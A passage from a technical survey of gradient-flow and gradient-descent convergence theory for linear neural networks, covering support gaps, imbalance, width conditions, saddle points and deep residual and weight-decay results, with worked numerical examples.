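They join u(i) and v(i) into one vector of d₀ + d entries and average its outer product with itself. This gives a covariance matrix Γ, computed without subtracting the mean. Its top left block A is the average of u(i)u(i)ᵀ, its bottom right block B is the average of v(i)v(i)ᵀ, and the other two blocks are W and its transpose.

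Under gradient flow,

dW/dt = −(EA + BE),

where E is the gradient of the loss with respect to W. As for any two-layer linear network, the smallest eigenvalue of the preconditioner is that of A plus that of B. The changes in A and B also depend only on Γ and the loss. Two networks with 100 and 10,000 neurons compute the same function throughout training if they start with the same Γ.

Zhang and Peyré run the flow m times faster to compensate for the factor 1/m. Dividing all their weights by √m gives a network without this factor, trained by ordinary gradient flow. Weights of variance σ² thus correspond to the initialisation scale s = σ/√m, and σ² is the quantity s²m. A fixed σ puts s at the lower end of the window of scales.

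### The support gap

Let J be the diagonal matrix with an entry of 1 for each input and −1 for each output. The two support margins are

a₊ = the largest a ≥ 0 for which Γ − aJ is positive semidefinite,
a₋ = the largest a ≥ 0 for which Γ + aJ is positive semidefinite,

and the support gap is g = a₊ + a₋.

With one input and one output, Γ is a 2 × 2 matrix. Suppose A = 2, B = 1 and W = 1. Then Γ − aJ has diagonal entries 2 − a and 1 + a and off-diagonal entries 1. Its determinant, 1 + a − a², reaches zero at a₊ = 1.618. In the same way, the determinant of Γ + aJ is 1 − a − a², which gives a₋ = 0.618. The support gap is 2.236, or √5. For any 2 × 2 covariance, the formula is

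g = √((A + B)² − 4W²).

Gradient flow leaves g unchanged, so A + B = √(g² + 4W²) at all times, and g is the smallest value that A + B can take. In the example, the loss initially falls at a relative rate of 2(A + B) = 6, and the support gap keeps this rate from dropping below 4.47.

A single neuron with weights u and v has g = |u² − v²|, the size of the imbalance in the scalar example. Two neurons can have a positive gap even when the layers are equally large. For example, the neurons (√2, 0) and (0, √2) have A = B = 1 and W = 0, so g = 2.

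In higher dimensions, the conservation law holds because the flow changes Γ into FΓFᵀ, where F is invertible and FJFᵀ = J. Therefore Γ − aJ becomes F(Γ − aJ)Fᵀ, which is positive semidefinite exactly when Γ − aJ was at the start, so both margins stay constant. The top left block of Γ − a₊J is A − a₊I, so no eigenvalue of A falls below a₊, and likewise no eigenvalue of B falls below a₋.

The support gap g is the difference between the (d+1)-th and the d-th smallest eigenvalue of JΓ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the imbalance matrix D that Min and colleagues use. If the inputs span the input space, g equals their level of imbalance Δ. For the squared loss, gradient flow therefore has the same guaranteed rate as in their imbalance bound. Zhang and Peyré extend that bound to other losses and add an explicit width condition and step size.

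### The theorem for gradient flow

The loss, as a function of W, must be K-smooth and satisfy the PL inequality with constant μ, but it need not be convex. For the squared loss, K/μ is again κ, with μ now the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XXᵀ.

Since A and B have eigenvalues of at least a₊ and a₋, the loss falls at a rate of at least g‖E‖², and the PL inequality makes ‖E‖² at least 2μ times the excess loss. If g is positive at the start, then

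ℓ(t) − ℓ* ≤ e^(−2μgt)·(ℓ(0) − ℓ*).

The weights also converge to a global minimum. If Γ starts as σ² times the identity, both margins equal σ² and the loss decays at least as fast as e^(−4σ²μt).

The theorem requires neither balance nor a deficiency margin, and it allows the preconditioner to change by any amount. For example, with one input, one output and σ = 1, A + B grows from 2 to 20 if the target is 10.

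The guaranteed rate is exact at the start of training from Γ = σ²I on whitened data, but it can be far too low later because the theorem does not account for the growth of the weights. For a target with a single singular value of 1 and σ² = 5, gradient flow takes 0.68 units of time to reduce the error a thousandfold, and the theorem's upper bound is 0.69. At σ² = 0.1, the flow takes 4.9 units and the bound is 34.5.

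### What happens without a gap

If g = 0, the flow may never reach the minimum. Zhang and Peyré give an example with two inputs and two outputs, where A = B = diag(1, 0) and W = 0. No neuron has any weight on the second input or the second output. If the target connects only the second input to the second output, the gradient of every weight is zero, and the loss stays at ½.

The average size of the weights cannot replace the gap. If the diagonal entries of A and B are δ and 2 − δ, their sum and the starting loss are the same for every δ. But g = 2δ, and the time needed to learn half of the target is at least ½·log(1 + 1/(2δ)), which grows without limit as δ approaches 0.

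Gradient flow can converge even when the gap is zero. Two equal scalar weights have g = 0, and gradient flow from them, for example from (0.01, 0.01), fits a positive target at an exponential rate. When the target is zero, it also converges, but the product of the weights shrinks only like 1/t.

### How wide the layer must be

Suppose the neurons are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with covariance Γ̄, which has rank r₀ and support gap ḡ. The covariance Γ of the m neurons actually drawn differs from Γ̄. For a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, Zhang and Peyré prove that if

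m ≥ C·(r₀ + log(2/δ)) / ε²,

with a universal constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ

(1 − ε)Γ̄ ≤ Γ ≤ (1 + ε)Γ̄

in the sense of positive semidefinite matrices. Since Γ̄ − a₊J is positive semidefinite, so is Γ − (1 − ε)a₊J. The same holds for a₋, so the gap, and with it the guaranteed rate, is at least 1 − ε times its value for Γ̄.

Independent Gaussian weights of equal variance have r₀ = d₀ + d, so the required width is linear in the dimensions, as in the earlier calculation based on the work of Min and colleagues. The width condition does not depend on the target or the loss, and therefore not on κ, whereas Du and Hu require a width that grows with κ³. In the new theorem, κ affects the rate through μ.

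The rank r₀ can be smaller than d₀ + d, but a positive gap requires it to be at least min(d₀, d). Zhang and Peyré reach this minimum by starting one layer at zero. If there are fewer outputs than inputs, they set the incoming weights to zero and draw the outgoing weights with variance 2σ². Then a₊ = 0, a₋ = 2σ² and the rank is d. The gap is still 2σ², and the required width is proportional to d + log(2/δ). The two-layer version of the zero-asymmetric initialisation of Wu and colleagues also has one zero layer, with a gap of 1, which gives their rate of e^(−2t).

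This saving does not extend to weights that all have the same variance. With one output and at least 16 times as many inputs as neurons, such a draw has g = 0 except with probability that decays exponentially in the number of inputs. Zhang and Peyré leave open whether gradient flow converges from these draws.

### Sixteen inputs and nine outputs

Preserving the rate does not keep the starting loss small. For whitened data, the average starting excess loss with Gaussian weights of variance σ² is

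½‖Φ‖² + σ⁴·d₀·d/(2m).

The second term comes from the random output of the untrained network. It depends on the product of the dimensions, so it can grow with them even when the width is proportional to their sum. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs, σ = 1 and m = 20,000, the term is 25. This matters little for gradient flow, which needs only about one more unit of time to remove a fiftyfold larger starting loss at the rate of 4.

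Zhang and Peyré ran their simulations with 16 inputs, 9 outputs, whitened data and a random target. They compared the flow for Γ̄ = I with finite networks of four widths, using five draws for each width. The table gives the gap that random matrix theory predicts for these widths, as a percentage of 2σ². The formulas hold for large matrices, so a typical draw at these sizes has a slightly larger gap than predicted. The last column applies when both layers are random.

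| Width m | Scale s for σ = 1 | Gap, both layers random | Gap, incoming weights zero | Extra starting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.18 | 5% | 22% | 2.25 |
| 128 | 0.088 | 44% | 54% | 0.56 |
| 512 | 0.044 | 70% | 75% | 0.14 |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 85% | 87% | 0.035 |

From 128 neurons upwards, quadrupling the width roughly halves the shortfall, as expected from the factor 1/ε² in the width condition. At 32 neurons, the rate guaranteed for two random layers is a small fraction of 4σ²μ.

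In a second simulation, Zhang and Peyré varied σ² and compared the loss with two guaranteed rates. One was 4σ²μ, and the other came from an older type of argument, which relies on gradient flow also conserving the determinant of Γ. For a target of norm 1 and σ = 1, the older argument guarantees a rate of order 10⁻²¹, while the support gap guarantees a rate of 4.

They also shrank one input direction and one output direction of Γ̄ together by a factor that they varied from 1 to 0, which reduced the gap from 2 to 0. They repeated all three simulations with a smoothed version of the lasso, a regression loss that penalises large entries of W. This loss has μ = 1 and K = 11. The formula for the gap stays the same because the penalty acts on W rather than on the separate layers.

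### Gradient descent

With finite steps, the margins change slightly at each update. Let ℓ₀ be the starting excess loss, b the largest eigenvalue of Γ at the start, and

I = 4√(ℓ₀/μ) / g.

If g > 0 and the step size satisfies

η ≤ g·e^(−2I)·min{1/(4b√(Kℓ₀) + 9√2·K·b²·e^(2I)), (√2 − 1)/(4ℓ₀)},

then every step multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − ημg/√2. The first term in the minimum makes the loss fall at every step, and the second limits the total change in the conserved quantities. The step size η is the same for the network without a factor in front.

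Some limit on the step size is necessary. For the two neurons (√2, 0) and (0, √2) and a target of 1, a step of size 1 moves the product from 0 to 2. The next step sets every weight to zero, and the weights stay there however long training continues.

However, the theorem's step-size limit is much stricter than necessary. With whitened data, Γ = I and a rank-one target of norm 1, the permitted step size is 0.00054, and reducing the loss by a factor of a million takes up to 18,000 steps. Near the minimum, step sizes up to 0.7 are stable. Most of the difference comes from the exponentials, which bound how much Γ can grow. In this example, they bound its largest eigenvalue by 17, but that eigenvalue only reaches 2.4.

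Because I contains 1/√μ, badly conditioned data reduce the step size exponentially. If μ falls to 0.1 while K = 1 and the starting loss stays at ½, the guaranteed number of steps rises from 18,000 to about 37 billion. Increasing σ² from 1 to 10 reduces it to about 3,750. For very large σ², the guaranteed factor per step approaches 1 − 2/(9κ), and the number of steps is again of the same order as for plain regression. However, training is lazy at that scale.

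These figures assume that the untrained network outputs exactly zero. Independent Gaussian weights add about σ⁴·d·‖X‖²/(2m) to the starting loss. As a result, I is at least about

√(2·d·r̃·κ/m)

however large σ is, where r̃ is the stable rank of the data. Keeping I below 1 requires a width of about 2·d·r̃·κ. So κ is absent from the width condition, but a width proportional to κ is needed if the permitted step size is not to become exponentially small. This is still two powers of κ less than in Du and Hu's theorem. Zhang and Peyré note that the step size can shrink as the dimensions grow for the same reason.

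Starting one layer at zero removes this random output. A large σ² can then make I small at a width proportional to the smaller of the two outer dimensions, so a larger scale again substitutes for extra width.

With heavy-ball momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, the guarantee again requires a large enough scale. The support margins are no longer conserved, and Zhang and Peyré's guarantee requires a condition on the starting energy and the damping. In their example with three inputs and two outputs, this condition can be met only if σ exceeds about 24, or s²m about 570. The condition is sufficient, and momentum may well work at smaller scales.

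### Deep residual networks, under a condition

The theorem extends to a chain of L residual blocks with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. Block j multiplies its input by I + W(j)/L, where W(j) is the end-to-end matrix of a two-layer network with its own covariance and support gap. Gradient flow conserves the margins of each block separately.

Let ḡ now be the average starting gap over the blocks, and let every starting covariance be positive definite. If no W(j) ever has a singular value above some B < L, the excess loss decays at least as fast as

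e^(−2μḡ(1 − B/L)^(2(L−1))·t).

For fixed B, the additional factor tends to e^(−2B) as the depth grows, which is 0.14 for B = 1 and 0.0025 for B = 3. It arises because the gradient for one block contains the product of all the others, which could be nearly singular. The bound B prevents this because it ensures that each block multiplies a vector's length by at least 1 − B/L.

The support gaps do not imply such a bound. Zhang and Peyré give a counterexample with one input, one output and the target −1, where every block starts from Γ = I, so every gap is 2. All blocks remain identical during training. With two or more blocks, each W(j) decreases towards −L, so each factor 1 + W(j)/L approaches zero from above. The network's output tends to zero and the loss to ½, much as in Arora and colleagues' counterexample with identity layers.

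This run fails because its blocks are identical, but the condition excludes the target −1 from any starting point. To reach −1, some factor 1 + W(j)/L must become negative, which requires W(j) < −L. For square matrices, the condition also excludes every target with a negative determinant, because I + W(j)/L has a positive determinant when the singular values of W(j) are below L. Half of all random Gaussian target matrices have a negative determinant.

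Other residual designs avoid this restriction. Wu and colleagues use no residual connection in the last layer, so that layer can reverse orientation. Zou and colleagues work in a wider hidden space, where their bound on the residual matrices corresponds to B = 0.5. Zhang and Peyré do not prove such a bound for their networks, and their gradient descent theorem covers only two layers.

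## Three or more layers from random weights without very large width (2021 to 2026)

Zhang and Peyré's result for deep residual networks holds only while every residual matrix stays small. For plain networks with at least three layers, the guarantees so far rely on very wide layers, on nearly balanced weights with a margin, or on special starting matrices. Without any of these, it is hard to prove even that gradient descent eventually reaches a global minimum.

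### Convergence for almost every start

Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, take up this weaker question for the squared loss and any data with invertible XXᵀ. Their first theorem shows that gradient descent converges to a critical point if the step sizes add up to infinity and each is small enough. The theorem doesn't assume balance, but the permitted step size depends on the imbalance. Let δ₀ be the largest singular value of any imbalance matrix at the start, and choose any δ > δ₀. The step size must satisfy

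η ≤ 2(δ − δ₀) / (4ℓ(0) + (δ − δ₀)·B),

where B bounds the curvature of the loss as long as the imbalance stays below δ. B grows roughly like L·K^(L−1), where K is a bound on the squared norm of each layer that itself contains the term (L+1)²δ.

The proof bounds the drift of the imbalance with the same kind of argument as the 2018 proof. Because the imbalance and the end-to-end matrix stay bounded, every layer does too, and Łojasiewicz's theorem on analytic functions then gives convergence to a single point. For example, a three-layer network with s²m = 1, as many inputs as hidden units and one output has an imbalance of about 4. If XXᵀ is the identity and the target has norm 1, the largest permitted step is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with about 0.01 for exactly balanced weights with the same end-to-end matrix.

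The second theorem concerns which critical point the weights reach. It requires step sizes fixed in advance, either constant or falling to zero no faster than 1/k at step k. With two layers, gradient descent then converges to a global minimum from every starting point in a bounded set except a subset of measure zero, though the theorem gives no rate. The result covers Gaussian weights at any scale and hidden layers of any width, even layers narrower than the input and output, as in autoencoders.

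For three or more layers, Nguegnang and colleagues prove a weaker result. From almost every initialisation, the end-to-end matrix converges to a matrix with the smallest loss among all matrices of some rank k, but the theorem doesn't determine k. On whitened data with target Φ = diag(1, ½), for example, the limit could be Φ itself, diag(1, 0) with loss 0.125, or the zero matrix with loss 0.625, but not diag(0, ½). They conjecture that k is always as large as possible, which would make the limit a global minimum.

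### Saddles without negative curvature

The gap between two and three layers comes from the saddles at these low-rank points. Gradient descent avoids strict saddles, which have a direction of negative curvature, from almost every starting point. Suppose a diagonal network has learned diag(1, 0) and the second diagonal entries of its layers are still zero. In a two-layer network, changing these entries to small values x and y changes the loss by −½xy + ½x²y², so there is negative curvature along x = y. With three layers, the leading term is −½xyz. The loss still falls if all three entries grow together, but no direction has negative curvature, so the saddle is not strict.

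Training is slow near such points. If all diagonal entries in the three-layer example start at 0.01, gradient flow learns the first singular value after about 100 units of time and the second after about 200, and the loss stays close to 0.125 in between. With two layers, these times are about 5 and 9. Wendin and Altafini describe this as typical of training from near the origin, with plateaus separated by sharp drops as the network learns the singular values from largest to smallest. A run stopped on a plateau looks as if it had converged to a matrix of lower rank.

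Imbalance can turn a non-strict saddle into a strict one. For three scalar weights and a target of 1, the saddle at the origin is non-strict, but the one at (0, 0, 1) is strict because the nonzero weight reduces the problem to two layers. The conservation law also restricts which saddles gradient flow can reach. All imbalances are zero at the origin, so gradient flow can converge to it only from exactly balanced initial weights, which independent Gaussian sampling produces with probability zero. With one unit per layer, the law rules out every saddle, because at least two weights are zero at any saddle and those weights must have started with equal magnitude. Gradient flow then reaches a minimum with probability one at any depth, though gradient descent from Xavier weights can take exponentially long. In wider networks, a low-rank saddle can have nonzero imbalance, so the conservation law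 alone no longer rules out every saddle.

In *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up*, Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025) treat distance and direction from a saddle separately. They study the polynomial formed by the lowest-order nonzero terms of the loss around the saddle, restricted to the sphere of directions. They call the saddle weakly strict if every stationary direction of this polynomial that doesn't lower the loss is unstable. The origin is weakly strict for a linear network of any depth, provided XYᵀ is not zero.

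They prove that gradient flow converges to a set of weakly strict saddles only from a measure-zero set of starting points, provided that the stationary directions are isolated points on the sphere. This condition holds for three scalar weights but fails for hidden layers with two or more units, because rotating the hidden units turns one stationary direction into a continuous family of them. Achour and colleagues conjecture that the condition is unnecessary. Even if they are right, their result for linear networks covers only saddles at which entire layers are zero, and a saddle such as diag(1, 0) need not be of this kind.

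Balanced weights are easier to analyse, but they lose the benefit of imbalance. *Training Linear Neural Networks* (Eftekhari, 2020) notes that gradient flow from balanced weights keeps the rank of the end-to-end matrix constant at all finite times. The rank can still drop in the limit if the smallest singular value approaches zero. Eftekhari rules this out for suitable balanced initialisations on whitened data when one layer has a single neuron, which includes every network with one output. The question remains open there for other architectures.

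### Four layers with a penalty on imbalance

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization Under Random Initialization*, prove convergence for several outputs without a wide layer. All four weight matrices are d × d, so the hidden layers are exactly as wide as the input and the output. The data are whitened, and all singular values of the target must equal the same number φ, which makes Φ a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. The weights are independent Gaussians of scale s. Gradient descent minimises

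½‖W − Φ‖² + (a/4)·Σⱼ ‖W(j)W(j)ᵀ − W(j+1)ᵀW(j+1)‖²,

so a penalty of strength a enforces balance.

For a failure probability δ, the scale may be at most φ^(1/4) divided by a polynomial in d and 1/δ. The penalty must be at least φ times a polynomial in d, 1/δ and log(φ^(1/4)/s). With a small enough step size, the total loss falls below ε within

(1/(ηφ^(3/2)))·poly(1/δ, d, φ^(1/4)/s, log(dφ²/ε))

steps. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ if the weights are complex, but only with probability close to ½ if they are real.

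The polynomials are very large. For d = 10 and φ = 1, the gradient-flow version of the proof requires s below 4 × 10⁻¹² and a penalty strength above 6 × 10²⁴, even with the smallest constants it allows. The second of its three stages then has a time limit of about 6 × 10³⁸. Part of this time is unavoidable at such a small scale, because even four equal scalar weights of size s need about 1/(2φs²) units of time to grow, which is 4 × 10²² here. The rest comes from crude estimates. The theorem shows that polynomial time is possible, but its numbers don't indicate what scale, penalty strength or training time is needed in practice.

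#### Real weights succeed half the time

The determinant of the end-to-end matrix W explains the probability of one half. Under gradient flow from exactly balanced weights, the rank of W is constant, so its determinant cannot pass through zero and keeps its sign. If det W and det Φ have opposite signs, W stays at least as far from Φ as the nearest singular matrix, which is at distance φ, so the loss never falls below ½φ². The two signs are independent and differ in half of all draws. A complex determinant can move around zero, which removes the obstruction. Wider hidden layers would not remove it, because the equation for balanced weights does not contain the hidden widths.

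This proof of failure covers exactly balanced weights, which correspond to an infinitely strong penalty. For finite a, the theorem leaves the other half of the real draws undecided. Without a penalty, unbalanced weights can change sign. For example, from the scalar start (0.02, −0.01) with target 1, gradient flow moves the second weight through zero after about 0.6 units of time and then converges. A strong penalty hinders this by shrinking the difference in size that lets one weight cross zero before the other. Enforcing balance makes the theorem's proof possible but may lower the chance of success.

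#### The three stages

In the first stage, the weights are so small that the loss hardly changes the end-to-end matrix, while the strong penalty brings the layers close to balance. Small weights alone would not balance the layers, because the ratio of the imbalance to the squared size of the layers does not depend on s. Luo and colleagues show that the penalty can change individual singular values a great deal but barely affects the largest and smallest across all four layers, so no layer becomes nearly singular while the penalty acts.

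For the second stage, one can rotate the coordinates so that Φ = φI, and write

W = VᵀMW(1), with V = W(2)⁻¹W(3)ᵀW(4)ᵀ and M = W(2)ᵀW(2).

If V equals W(1), W is symmetric and positive semidefinite, so it has no directions with the wrong sign. The proof tracks the difference W(1) − V and the sum W(1) + V. The difference stays on the order of the starting weights, up to factors of d and 1/δ. Each singular value x of the sum obeys d(x²)/dt ≥ φx⁴, up to constants, while x is small, so it keeps growing until it reaches the size of a fully trained layer. This prevents any layer from losing rank and keeps training away from the saddles. If the determinant has the wrong sign, the corresponding sum in the balanced case has a zero singular value that stays zero throughout training.

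In the third stage, all singular values of the layers are bounded below, and the loss decays like e^(−φ^(3/2)·t). Linear convergence therefore begins only after a delay of order 1/s², which does not depend on the target accuracy.

#### What blocks five layers

Two steps of the proof limit the depth. For exactly balanced weights, the quantity that measures the difference never increases at any depth. Luo and colleagues prove this in two ways. One proof uses the derivatives of the singular vectors and is hard to extend to approximately balanced weights. The other works directly with the layers and does extend, but only for even depths, which excludes networks with three or five layers.

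This step of the proof would also work for six layers, but the next one does not, because the steady growth of the sum is proved only for depth four and a target with equal singular values. A general target would also need a different argument for directions that the network learns at different times, and a low-rank target would need one for directions that should stay at zero.

### One output, with balance produced by growth

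Networks with a single output do not need a penalty. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (October 2026) studies gradient flow on the expected loss, with hidden widths proportional to the number of inputs d₀. Each weight has variance σ² divided by the number of inputs to its layer, so σ² corresponds to s²m, as in the work of Zhang and Peyré.

The analysis starts from the size ρ = ‖W‖^(1/L), which is the typical size of one layer once the layers are balanced. With high probability, the imbalance is at most a constant times σ², so small weights are nearly balanced relative to their size once ρ reaches order 1. For a single output, small enough σ and sufficiently many inputs, the 2026 paper proves that training from independent Gaussian weights gets that far, the step that was missing for the 2018 theorem. Near the origin ρ grows at a rate of order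 ρ^(L−1), so the escape takes a time of order

log(1/σ) for two layers, and σ^(−(L−2)) for three or more.

At σ = 0.1, ignoring constants, this is 10 units for three layers, 100 for four and 10,000 for six. For four layers the dependence is 1/s², as in the theorem of Luo and colleagues.

#### Training time after the escape

The paper then assumes that the eigenvalues of the input covariance fall like i^(−α) and the coefficients of the target like i^(−β). The exponent p = (α + 2β − 1)/α measures how easy the task is. If p is below 1, much of the target lies in input directions with little variance. After the escape, the loss falls like

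- t^(−pL/(1+p(L−1))) if p < 1,
- t^(−1)·(log t)^(−(L−1)/L) if p = 1,
- t^(−p) if p > 1.

Depth therefore speeds up gradient flow only on difficult tasks. The table shows the case p = 0.4.

| Depth L | Exponent of the loss | Factor in time for a tenfold lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 316 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 56 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 24 |

The speed-up comes from the size of the preconditioner. For nearly balanced weights and one output, the preconditioner is approximately ρ^(2(L−1)) times the identity, plus a term that acts only along the current end-to-end vector. In rescaled time τ, where dτ/dt = ρ^(2(L−1)), the loss falls like τ^(−p) at every depth. If p < 1, ‖W‖² keeps growing like τ^(1−p) as the network learns weaker directions, so τ advances faster and faster in a deep network. If p > 1, ‖W‖ levels off, and τ then advances at a roughly constant rate.

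Gradient descent may not benefit in the same way. A larger preconditioner requires smaller steps, and at the largest stable step size each step advances τ by at most about a constant. As a function of the number of such steps, the loss would again fall with exponent p at every depth. The paper leaves open the case of training with finite steps.

These power laws describe training until the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance starts to matter, after which the loss decays exponentially in τ. With α = 1 and 1,000 inputs, κ is 1,000, and Du and Hu's width condition requires at least 10¹² units per layer, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The 2026 paper uses layers of about 1,000 units, but it also leaves its constants unspecified and does not define "sufficiently many inputs".

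The required scale depends on the task. For p < 1, σ only has to be below a constant that does not depend on the dimension. For p > 1, σ² must be at most a constant times d₀^(−α(p−1)), because ‖W‖ stops growing and the effect of the initial weights does not fade on its own. On difficult tasks, even the standard choice σ = 1 gives the same power law, because the layers grow until the initial imbalance is negligible.

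#### Experiments

In simulations with 2,048 inputs and five random draws, the fitted exponents followed the predictions across p and depth. With σ = 1 and p = 0.4, they approached the predictions as the number of inputs grew, in runs with up to 8,192 inputs, but did so more slowly in deeper networks. The layers are predicted to grow little from their initial size. For α = 1 and 8,192 inputs, the predicted growth in ρ, up to constants, is only about fourfold with two layers and twofold with four.

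On a regression task built from the CIFAR-5M images, where p is about 0.48, deeper linear networks with σ = 1 reduced the loss faster. ReLU networks showed a weaker version of the same pattern. At p = 0.6 deeper networks had lower loss late in training, but at p = 1.4 the loss curves crossed and depth gave no consistent advantage.

### Weight decay with a wide Gaussian start

Weight decay, which adds (λ/2)·Σⱼ‖W(j)‖² to the loss, also reduces imbalance. Under gradient flow every imbalance matrix shrinks exactly in proportion to e^(−2λt), because the decay pulls all layers towards zero at the same relative rate. But Laus and colleagues' theorem for deep networks uses the decay for a different purpose, and relies on wide layers to keep the preconditioner well conditioned, as Du and Hu's does.

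Their networks reconstruct signals with d entries from d₀ < d measurements, which must approximately preserve the lengths of the signals. The weights in the first layer have variance 1/d₀ and those in all other layers 1/m, a common default in practice. With r̃ the stable rank of the signals, the width must satisfy

m ≥ C·d·r̃·poly(L, κ).

The result holds at any depth, with no condition on balance, the margin or the number of training examples. The scale is fixed, with s²m = 1 in the hidden layers.

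The decay strength is proportional to an accuracy parameter γ between 0 and 1, and training has two phases. In the first, the error shrinks by a factor of at most about 1 − 1/(32κ) per step until it is 80γ/L times the norm of the signals. In the second, it may rise again, but only to a constant times γ. Meanwhile the decay removes the random output that would otherwise survive for inputs outside the span of the training measurements. Each step multiplies the starting weights behind this output by a factor slightly below 1, and after

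T = (2Lκ·log(m)/γ)·√(d/d₀)

steps the output in these directions is at most m^(−c) for some constant c > 0.

Clearing these directions takes much longer than fitting the data. With five layers, 200 signal entries, 100 measurements, κ = 1, m = 400 and γ = 0.01, the first phase takes fewer than 100 steps, while T is about 8,500. Halving γ doubles T. The result allows any depth because the wide layers replace the balance used in the four-layer proof, but the required width still grows with depth and κ.
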